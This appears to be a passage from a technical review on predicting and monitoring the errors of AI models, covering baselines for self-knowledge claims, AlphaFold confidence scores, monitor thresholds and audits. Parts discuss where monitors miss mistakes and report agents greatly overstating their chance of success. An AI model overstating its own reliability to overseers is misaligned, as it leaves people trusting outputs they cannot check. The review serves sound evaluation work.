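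Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels per input. Their method guarantees that the estimate of irreducible uncertainty is right on average over all inputs that receive the same prediction. Two labels per input are enough when the measure is based on p*(1 − p*), because the chance that both labels are "yes" is p*². The average of p*(1 − p*) is then the share of "yes" labels minus the share of pairs in which both are "yes". This gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the ambiguous X-rays and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the clear ones. Measures based on logarithms need more labels.

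They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by at least 50 people. They used half the images to fit the estimates and half to test them. The estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two gave a clear benefit. Images with mostly reducible uncertainty tended to show objects that people recognised easily, but from odd angles or in close-up. Those with mostly irreducible uncertainty were often of poor quality, and people disagreed about them. The test compared averages within 100 groups of images, so it doesn't confirm the estimate for any single photograph.

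More recently, Rabanser and Papernot separated irreducible noise from the classifier's limits to explain why monitors fall short of a perfect ordering. Both terms depend on true probabilities, which researchers can set in artificial data but would have to estimate from repeated labels elsewhere. Their formula for the classifier's limits takes the gap between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability of a "yes", which doesn't measure reducible error. If "yes" has a 10% chance, the best answer is "no", which is right 90% of the time. The formula gives 0.8, although no classifier could do better.

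Repeated labels are often unavailable. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a patient's health outcome happens only once. A second doctor can give another opinion about an X-ray, but pairs of opinions only show how far the base model is from what doctors tend to think. If doctors with the same training share a mistake, a base model that copies it will appear to have no reducible error.

Asking a language model each question twice can show whether its error model could be improved. Suppose the error model gives each of 1,000 questions a 50% chance of a wrong answer, and a tester grades two answers to each. If the language model gets every question right half the time, the two grades will differ on about 500 questions, and the error model's predictions are as good as they can be. If the language model always gets the same 500 questions right and the other 500 wrong, the grades will never differ,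 and a better error model could, in principle, tell the two sets apart.

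## Comparison with simple signals and outside predictors

An error model for dictation could score well by learning only that long messages recorded in the street contain more mistakes. Recording length and noise level would rank the messages in much the same way, and would also do so for a rival company's recogniser. A good score against measured errors therefore doesn't show whether an error model beats a simple signal, whether it beats an outside predictor given the same input, or whether it predicts this base model's mistakes better than other models' mistakes. An error model isn't worth building if it can't beat a simple signal. If it only matches an outside predictor, it may still make a good monitor, but it is no evidence that the base model has any information about its own errors.

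### The softmax score as a baseline

For a classifier, the signal that takes the least computation is the softmax score, the probability the classifier gives to its own answer. Jaeger and colleagues used their FD-Shifts benchmark to compare it with 12 alternatives. Eight of these are calculated from a trained classifier: the entropy of its probabilities, its largest output before conversion to a probability (the maximum logit), the distance between an image's representation and those of the training images, and five scores computed from 50 runs with dropout left on. The other four come from ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor, which change or extend the training.

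The researchers used six sets of images, including tissue slides, wildlife camera photographs and house numbers. They tested the classifiers on familiar images and under several kinds of shift. For example, a classifier that tells apes from bears might be shown a kind of ape missing from its training data, a blurred ape, a meerkat, or a house number from an unrelated dataset.

No alternative consistently beat the softmax score on AURC, the average error rate among accepted outputs (lower is better). The softmax score, from one run or averaged over the 50 dropout runs, was best or close to best on familiar images and on every shift except new categories. The maximum logit and the distance score did best on images from unrelated datasets, but lost most of that advantage when the new categories resembled the old ones.

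In its original paper, ConfidNet, an error model attached to the classifier, had a better AUROC than the dropout-averaged softmax score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result. But averaging over dropout runs also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged softmax score had a better AURC than ConfidNet on both sets. The table gives AURC in thousandths for familiar images.

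| Images | Softmax, one run | Softmax, 50 dropout runs | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |

The gap on CIFAR-10 is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the gap on CIFAR-100 is larger. On tissue slides, ConfidNet did much better than either softmax score, although results varied so much between runs that the researchers averaged ten of them. Overall, no alternative works best on every task, but a developer could still find one that works best on theirs.

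Because AURC also rewards accuracy, these figures can't show whether ConfidNet learned anything that the softmax score misses. Testing that requires comparing their AUROCs on one frozen classifier.

Such comparisons also need a correctly computed baseline. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding can make the softmax score much less accurate at ranking outputs. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a computer stores a probability of 0.99999999 as exactly 1. All outputs that round to 1 then tie, and the score can't rank them. For an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the images. On the same images, the softmax score's AUROC was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. An error model with an AUROC of 0.90 would seem to beat the 32-bit baseline but would clearly lose to the 64-bit one. Rounding had little effect on less accurate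 classifiers, which are rarely so certain. Developers can avoid the problem by using 64-bit numbers or by shrinking the raw outputs before converting them to probabilities.

On medical images, Bernhardt and colleagues likewise found no method that consistently beat the softmax score.

### Cheap signals for language models

Later comparisons on language models are less one-sided. *The Illusion of Progress* compares perplexity, which needs one answer, with semantic entropy, which needs ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. With labels from a language-model judge, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.760 for Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.725 for perplexity. For Mistral-7B the figures were 0.712 and 0.570. When the prompt included five example answers, perplexity was slightly better for Llama (0.784 against 0.773), while semantic entropy was still clearly better for Mistral.

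The same researchers report that the mean and standard deviation of answer length matched or outperformed semantic entropy. But word-overlap labels are biased towards length, and length came last in Santilli and colleagues' experiments when language-model judges supplied the labels. Length is still worth including as a baseline, because it takes almost no computation and a high score for it may indicate a fault in the labels.

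The text of a question can also predict a model's mistakes. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 language models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They then picked one or two typical models per benchmark, asked each one 20 times, and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this confidence with a simple classifier that used only surface features of the text, and with the average of all the models' single replies. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the typical model's correctness.

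| Benchmark and model | Model's own "yes" share | Question text only | Average of all models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.532 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.630 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.750 |
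| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.751 |

On legal questions, the crude text classifier did much better than the model's own confidence, which was worse than guessing. The classifier roughly tied on two benchmarks and did worse on the rest. It was trained on correctness labels, an advantage the models' replies did not have. But a stronger question-only predictor would probably be harder to beat.

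### Predicting another model's mistakes

The average of all the models' replies beat the model's own confidence in six of seven rows and tied in the seventh. Part of that lead comes from averaging, which removes the quirks of single models. The rest is possible because many of the same questions are hard for different language models.

This overlap makes older results harder to interpret. Kadavath and colleagues called their trained estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". A model could produce the same scores by learning which questions are hard for any language model, without the self-knowledge the name suggests. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600 and wrong on 200, A alone is right on 100, and B alone is right on the other 100. Someone who knows only which questions B got right can predict A's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.76.

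A fair test therefore builds error models on both A and B, and trains each of them to predict both models' mistakes. The results might look like this:

| | AUROC for A's mistakes | AUROC for B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Error model built on A | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Error model built on B | 0.78 | 0.74 |

A's error model leads B's by 0.04 on both A's mistakes and B's, so it is the better predictor overall. The average is 0.78 both for models predicting themselves and for models predicting each other. A tester who looked only at A's mistakes would wrongly conclude that A has special access to its own errors.

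Xiao and colleagues ran this test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When the error models could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' mistakes. The researchers think this is because Qwen knows more of the right answers. When the error models saw only the questions, the two did about equally well. For example, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

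Those two figures are weak evidence, though. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have scored about the same. Both models could have reached their scores without learning anything about individual questions.

The researchers' classifier for eight language models gives better evidence because they report its AUROC. It reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, while a classifier trained on Phi-3-mini's own record reached 0.853. The general classifier was trained on about eight times as many examples, which may explain its lead, but it still predicted Phi-3-mini's mistakes well without that model's record. When the researchers removed the models' names from the training examples, the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the classifier had learned must apply to many models.

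#### Questions on which models differ

Shared mistakes could also hide real self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the internal representations of three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and later added a larger one. Each probe predicted whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using a representation of the question from either the target itself or another network.

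On full sets of factual questions, the AUROC of a model's own probe differed from that of the best outside probe by −0.014 to +0.021. Only Gemma-2-9B had a clear advantage, and its representations were also the best at predicting other models' mistakes, as in the invented table. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, about a fifth of the total. On these questions, each of the three original models' own probes did better than the outside probes on all three factual datasets, but the researchers found no such advantage in mathematics.

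This is the best evidence here that a model's representations contain some information about its own correctness that outside predictors lack, but the amount is small. With the larger model included, the published differences on two of the factual datasets imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers. Selecting only questions where exactly one of A and B is right also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. If B's representation reflects whether B will be right, it predicts the opposite of whether A will be right on every one of these questions. Users also can't identify these questions beforehand, because that requires knowing the right answers.

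In a related test of stated confidence, Moran and Whiting checked, for each pair of models, whether the one that claimed it could answer a question was also the one that got it right. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Even this weak relation disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

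The MATH benchmark seemed to be an exception, but the relation appeared mostly in pairs where only one model was trained to reason step by step. The reasoning models often tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. That can produce a useful confidence score, but it takes about as much computation as answering and doesn't require any stored knowledge of the model's own abilities. The test is also rather coarse, because two models that both reply "yes" count as equally confident even if one is nearly certain and the other is barely above its threshold.

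### What correctness training teaches

An error model can use information specific to the base model and still miss the base model's most confident mistakes. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) updated the P(IK) approach with ten open language models and multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at 0.04 with their accuracy, measured as the probability they assigned to the correct option on a question. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data.

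The researchers then asked whether the trained estimates followed accuracy or output consistency, which depends only on how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01 if the favoured option is wrong.

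For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from new specialties. Across all ten models, the estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on questions further from it.

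Consistency is specific to the model, and an outside predictor can't infer it from the question alone. But it measures how stable the model's answer is, not whether the answer is true. Researchers can compute it from the option probabilities without any training, so it belongs among the baselines. An error model that has a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is worth training only if consistency alone has a lower correlation.

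*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a similar pattern in probes. A model usually judges correctly whether an answer is right, so a probe trained on correctness may learn the model's judgement instead. In cases where correctness and the model's judgement clearly differed, the probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

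### Predictions about behaviour in general

Researchers have also tested whether models can predict behaviour other than mistakes. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They measured how often each model showed these behaviours under different conditions, asked the models to predict the rates, and computed the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

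When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. When they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35, though here too, averaging removes some noise. Without this averaging, each model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

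Most of these evaluations have little to do with error prediction. The closest one measures how a model's accuracy varies between exam subjects. The models' own predictions correlated with their accuracy at 0.43, compared with 0.62 for the average of other models' predictions and 0.83 for other models' measured accuracy. This is a good reason to use other models' results as a baseline when predicting error rates by subject.

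This is much weaker evidence against self-knowledge, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in accuracy was specific to one model, so there was almost nothing for self-knowledge to predict. A subject average also doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. For stated confidence, it also matters that the models predicted higher accuracy when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

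Other tests of whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour have given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, with no advantage for self-prediction. Even a clear advantage in predicting behaviour would not carry over to predicting correctness, because a model can predict its own answer by working it out in advance without learning whether the answer is true.

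### Which uses need self-specific knowledge

A hospital should use an outside predictor if it catches more mistakes than the base model's own error predictions for the same number of false alarms, even if the base model has some information about its own errors. An outside predictor can also work without access to the base model's internal numbers.

Choosing between models requires information about their different strengths. In the example, models A and B are each right on 700 of the 1,000 questions. Perfect choices between them would give 800 right answers, but an error model that uses only question difficulty can get no more than 700. It could still save money by sending only the hard questions to a third, stronger model.

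Information about a particular model's errors can come from records of its output, without access to its internal representation. If an update damages a speech recogniser's handling of numbers, a predictor trained on other recognisers will miss the problem, but one retrained on the damaged recogniser's transcripts can learn to predict these errors.

Only claims about self-knowledge need proof that the model has information outsiders lack. A developer who says that a model knows when it is wrong, or who treats its reports about itself as special evidence, has to show that the model predicts its own errors better than an outside predictor with the same inputs and training examples.

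### A minimum set of baselines

The comparisons below cover both kinds of claim. A developer who needs only a monitor can leave out the last one.

| Comparison | What it means if the error model does no better |
|---|---|
| A constant equal to the base model's average error | It has no useful information about individual outputs |
| The base model's own probabilities, as a softmax score, perplexity or output consistency (or the self-entropy predictor, for the size of a loss) | It adds nothing to what the base model already provides |
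| Length of the input and output, and the average error for each topic or source | It may have learned only surface features |
| A small classifier trained on the input alone | It may have learned only which inputs are hard |
| An outside model of similar size, with the same inputs and labels | It gives no evidence of special access to the base model's errors |
| The same predictions scored against other models' mistakes | It predicts difficulty in general, not this model's errors |

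The tester should give all the trained predictors the same training examples, score them on the same outputs with the same labels, and tune the baselines as carefully as the error model. A weak outside model would make self-knowledge look more likely than it is, just as rounding makes the softmax score look worse than it is.

Two predictors with the same AUROC may contain different information. To check, a tester can fit one regression to the simple signals and another to the simple signals plus the error model's prediction, then compare their Brier scores on held-out outputs. Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar test on predictions of behaviour. After they accounted for how other models behaved, predictions from models that had seen the test questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the models' own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). The predictions therefore added information beyond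 the other models' behaviour, although it could be general knowledge about the questions that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect.

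## Evidence from new data and deployed systems

An error model can do well in every test described so far and still fail in use, because those tests rely on outputs that someone collected and graded beforehand. Once people depend on the error model, its inputs and base model can change. Users may not notice, because they often never learn the right answers.

### Why a good score may not last

A held-out score can fail to last for at least five reasons, and each needs its own check.

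The developer may have fitted the error model to the base model's errors on its own training data. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, note that this is common practice for monitors of image classifiers. Their two CIFAR-10 classifiers were wrong on 7% and 8% of test images. One of Guérin and colleagues' classifiers was wrong on only 0.25% of its training images. An error model fitted to the training images would predict far too few errors on new ones. The developer can check for this problem by comparing the base model's error rate on the examples used to fit the error model with its rate on new data. If the rates differ much, the developer should refit the error model to errors on held-out data.

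Tuning an error model on a test set can also make its score on that set too high. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of an error model on 1,000 outputs that include 20 mistakes. All ten have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06. If their chance variations were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.89 on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because all ten versions are tested on the same outputs, but it doesn't disappear. The developer should choose between versions on one set and score the winner once on another. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that keeps these two sets separate when it tunes monitors.

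The inputs a model receives can change after it is tested. Azeem and colleagues compared how well 19 monitors detected altered images given to a network that reads handwritten digits. A monitor called GradNorm had the best AUROC for images with added noise, 0.89, but its AUROC for images with inverted colours was 0, meaning it rated inverted images as more familiar than ordinary ones. Another monitor, MDS, scored 0.62 on noise and 1.00 on inverted colours. These scores are for out-of-distribution detection, but an error model's performance can vary just as much between kinds of input. Reporting results separately for each kind of input, and repeating the test on recent inputs, would help check for this.

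Updating the base model can ruin a signal that used to work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success at each step of a task. Before training, the entropy of the model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC above 0.578 in the text game TextWorld. After training, entropy's AUROC in the same game was 0.399, worse than guessing. Training had made the model more certain of its wording, and its average entropy had fallen about sixfold. A monitor that still used the old entropy threshold would probably have accepted almost every step. The only way to check whether a signal still works after an update is to rerun the validation on the updated model's outputs.

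Finally, people act on the estimates. If the phone underlines a risky message, the speaker may correct it before sending. A developer who grades the sent text will find few mistakes in underlined messages and wrongly conclude that the error model raises false alarms, so she should store and grade the recogniser's original output. Speakers may also speak more clearly once they see the underlining, which changes how often the recogniser fails. To measure that effect, she can hide the underlining on a small random share of messages, if mistakes in them would do little harm.

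### AlphaFold's confidence score

Few error models have been tested against as many new measurements as AlphaFold's. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and AlphaFold predicts where each residue lies once the chain has folded. It also gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The true score, lDDT, compares distances between nearby atoms in the prediction with the same distances in an experimental structure. *Fold or flop* (2026) explains that the developers trained a separate head of the network to predict each residue's lDDT, using proteins with known structures. By convention, a pLDDT above 90 means very high confidence, and a pLDDT below 50 means very low confidence.

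The first major evidence about AlphaFold's accuracy came from CASP14, a blind contest in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) cites a report on the contest that found AlphaFold's accuracy competitive with the best experimental results. The contest shows that the base model is good, but testing pLDDT, the model's prediction of its own lDDT score, requires comparing it with measured lDDT for each residue.

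AlphaFold's developers made that comparison on recent structures that they had kept out of training. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report results for 10,215 protein chains with about 2.8 million residues. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.73, and the best straight line through the data was

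measured score = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

By this line, residues with a pLDDT of 90 have an average measured score of 88.9, and those with a pLDDT of 50 average 50.3. This is strong evidence that the head is calibrated on average, in the units it was trained to predict.

Terwilliger and colleagues ran an independent test with a different measure of error. They laid each predicted structure over the experimental one and measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its true position, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre).

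| pLDDT | Median error (Å) | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Some disagreement is normal even between experiments. When researchers crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the median difference was 0.3 Å, and 5% of residues differed by more than 2 Å.

The score ranks residues well, but one in ten of the most confident predictions is badly misplaced. This is consistent with the calibration result because the two tests measure different errors. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and AlphaFold predicts the wrong angle. Most distances within each half are correct, so the measured lDDT is high. But if a researcher lines up one half with the experimental structure, the other half will be several ångströms from its true position.

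Much of the error in Terwilliger and colleagues' sample was of this long-range kind. The median difference between predicted and experimental structures was 1.0 Å. It fell to 0.4 Å once smooth, large-scale distortions were removed, the same as for pairs of experimental structures treated the same way. A chemist who wants a drug to fit between the two halves therefore can't rely on pLDDT. Another AlphaFold score, pTM, covers the overall arrangement of a chain. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between pTM and its measured equivalent on 151 long chains.

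The details of a residue can also be wrong. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, about 20% of side chains (the parts that branch off the main chain) had a different shape from the experimental model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the experimental data. When pairs of experimental structures were compared, the figures were 6% and 2%.

The sample was also easier to predict than the proteins many users care about. In the sample, 86% of residues had a pLDDT above 90 and 2% had one below 70, compared with 36% and 42% in human proteins. If the error rates in the table applied to both, about 13% of residues in the sample would be more than 2 Å off, against just over 40% in human proteins. The figure for human proteins is only a rough illustration, because the error rate for the lowest band comes from few residues and many low-confidence regions of human proteins have no fixed structure to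 compare with. Still, the difference is a reason for validation reports to give error rates for each band as well as an overall average.

The researchers also used AlphaFold's predictions to help produce the experimental maps, and kept only the best 102 of the 215 maps. That selection probably favoured proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, so the error rates may be lower than they would be for proteins in general.

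#### Reuse as a sign of flexibility or binding

Biologists soon began to use pLDDT, AlphaFold's estimate of its own accuracy, to find disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold tends to give these regions low scores. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested this use on a benchmark with its own labels, and pLDDT identified disordered regions with an AUROC of 0.897. Another head, which they had trained to predict whether a residue would be visible in experiments at all, did better, with an AUROC of 0.921, because its training target was closer to disorder.

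Others went further and treated pLDDT as a measure of how much a folded region moves. *AlphaFold2 models indicate that protein sequence determines both structure and dynamics* (2022) reports close agreement between scores derived from pLDDT and movement in computer simulations. It suggests that a low pLDDT may reflect flexibility instead of low confidence.

Comparisons with laboratory measurements were less favourable. Carugo (2023), in *pLDDT Values in AlphaFold2 Protein Models Are Unrelated to Globular Protein Local Flexibility*, compared pLDDT with B-factors, which describe how blurred each atom looks in a crystal, and found almost no correlation, whether the crystals were measured at room temperature or cold. Gavalda-Garcia, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradations in protein dynamics captured by experimental NMR*, used nuclear magnetic resonance, which can measure movement in solution.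 They found that pLDDT separates ordered residues from disordered ones but doesn't reflect the degrees of movement in between.

These results are more compatible than they first seem. Disorder strongly affects whether a prediction can match an experiment, so a good error model should respond to it. *LoRA-DR-suite* (2025) supports this with 2,009 protein chains, in which low pLDDT was associated with regions that are ordered in some experiments and disordered in others. Within a well-folded protein, however, a residue that moves slightly may still be easy to predict, while a rigid one may be hard to predict because AlphaFold was trained on few similar proteins. Movement and prediction error are therefore different quantities, and calibration for one is weak evidence of calibration for the other.

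*Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* (2025) uses pLDDT to estimate which parts of a protein will change shape when it binds to another. It compares the score with measured changes between bound and unbound structures, which is the right kind of test for that use. But a high pLDDT doesn't show that a binding site has the right shape for a drug, because AlphaFold's prediction doesn't account for the drug molecule. Terwilliger and colleagues looked at 733 residues that the original experimenters had mentioned by name, often because of their function. The predicted side chains of 53 of them (7%) clearly conflicted with the experimental data, the same share as for residues in general.

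### Thresholds for failures nobody has seen

A monitor also needs a threshold, and a developer can choose one only from the failures she has. Dang and colleagues tested how much this matters for monitors that reject image classifiers' mistakes. They used three sets of images, with two classifiers for each set and four monitors for each classifier. They tested each of the 24 monitors on nine threats, such as new kinds of object, blurred images and images altered by an attacker, for 216 cases in all.

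For each case, they chose the threshold on one of four datasets: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus the coming threat, ordinary images plus the other eight threats, or ordinary images plus all nine threats. They then tested every threshold on new ordinary images mixed with the coming threat.

Thresholds worked best when they were chosen using examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Several older studies in effect gave their monitors this advantage by tuning on half of the evaluation data. This matters when interpreting their results, because a deployed monitor may not have the same advantage.

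Adding the other eight threats seems like a sensible substitute, but it didn't help. The best approach without advance knowledge was to use ordinary images alone and choose the threshold with the highest g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of mistakes rejected × share of correct outputs accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, but it can still have a high F1 score, which is the more common metric. If 60% of the examples are mistakes, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75. When Dang and colleagues first used F1, the chosen threshold rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments.

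The study compares the four approaches by average rank and statistical significance. This supports their order but doesn't measure how many more mistakes a user would let through without advance examples. The 216 cases also share six classifiers, so they are not independent. A developer can directly measure the effect of lacking examples on her own system by leaving out one known kind of failure, choosing the threshold without it, and counting how many of those failures the monitor misses.

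### Can agents foresee their own failures?

Language-model agents carry out long tasks by themselves, such as editing code or searching the web. Developers want an agent to predict failure before it has wasted time or done damage. Studies from the past year report mixed results.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, when it could only read the code, and again after seeing the finished change.

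| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance. The forecasts seem to distinguish success from failure less well once the agent has seen the work, but 100 tasks are too few to establish this. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the first AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

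Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. The instruction lowered forecasts about equally for good and bad work, so the agent got no better at telling them apart. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 by fitting a curve to the original forecasts. Because those forecasts only weakly separated good work from bad, the fitted forecasts must stay close to 35% for every task, much like the constant prediction that is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless.

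Forecasts also don't reliably improve as a model works through a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a new forecast after every action on 500 programming tasks. Only four ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

When a model researches a question on the web, its errors are easier to predict at the last step than earlier. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on hard questions that take many searches. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested averaged above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through.

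Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one such switch. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador was 70% confident in its first search, which it soon gave up, and 95% confident in the answer it later found by another route. Its early confidence was in a plan that had no bearing on the result. The researchers therefore recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. The figure of 0.85 supports using final confidence this way, but it does not support stopping an agent halfway.

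#### What a trained forecast learns

Training can improve early forecasts, although some of the improvement may come from simple signals. Hathidara rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of the task, and scored its forecasts at every step:

| Setting | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
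| TextWorld (text games) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three settings, a predictor that ignores the agent's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the trained agent. If failed attempts tend to run until time is up, counting steps is enough to detect failure. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and length could explain, the AUROCs were still 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the trained confidence contains information beyond those two factors. However, the steps came from recordings of the untrained agent, so the trained agent was predicting the untrained agent's success rather than its own.

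A separate experiment trained and tested the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld. Four versions of the reward raised the AUROC for the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. A control that rewarded only the correct format raised it by 0.02, which could be due to chance. The trained agent could recognise from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, which is enough for deciding whether to give a task to a person. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is necessary for deciding whether to restart an attempt.

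Probes, which make predictions from an agent's internal representations, may be another option. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) report in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* that probes consistently did better than signals from the agent's text, across three model families and three kinds of programming task. Probes would need the same controls for step number and difficulty.

### Selective review

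In the earlier example of alarms, a monitor flagged 585 of 10,000 outputs and caught 90 of the 100 mistakes. If reviewers check only the flagged outputs, they find and correct those 90 mistakes but never see the other 10, which are among the 9,415 accepted outputs. Their records would be the same whether the monitor had missed no mistakes or 1,000.

The bank has the reverse problem, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. The same problem arose in another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, where models chose whether to accept paid programming jobs and got feedback only on the jobs they accepted. The researchers could still count the jobs that the models wrongly declined, because they had tested the models on the jobs separately.

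To find the missed mistakes, auditors have to check a random sample of accepted outputs. But a sample of 1,000 contains only about one of the 10 mistakes on average, and has about a one in three chance of containing none. Even if the auditors find exactly one, the 95% interval for the number of missed mistakes runs from one to about 50, so the monitor's recall could be from about 64% to 99%.

Repeated audits give a better estimate of recall. If the service produces 10,000 outputs a week and the team audits 1,000 of the accepted ones, the auditors should find about 21 missed mistakes in 20 weeks. Recall is then probably between 86% and 94%, provided nothing has changed in that time.

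The team can find missed mistakes faster by auditing more of the outputs just below the threshold. It can then weight the results so that they represent all accepted outputs. It should still audit some outputs with the lowest predicted error, since it would otherwise miss confident mistakes. The auditors shouldn't see the predicted error, because it could influence their judgement.

#### How many mistakes a test needs

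A monitor that catches all of a few known mistakes may still miss many others. If it misses a share m of all mistakes, its chance of catching n randomly chosen mistakes in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the m for which this chance is 5%.

| Known mistakes, all caught | Miss rate could still be | Outputs to label if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
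| 59 | 5% | 5,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 29,900 |

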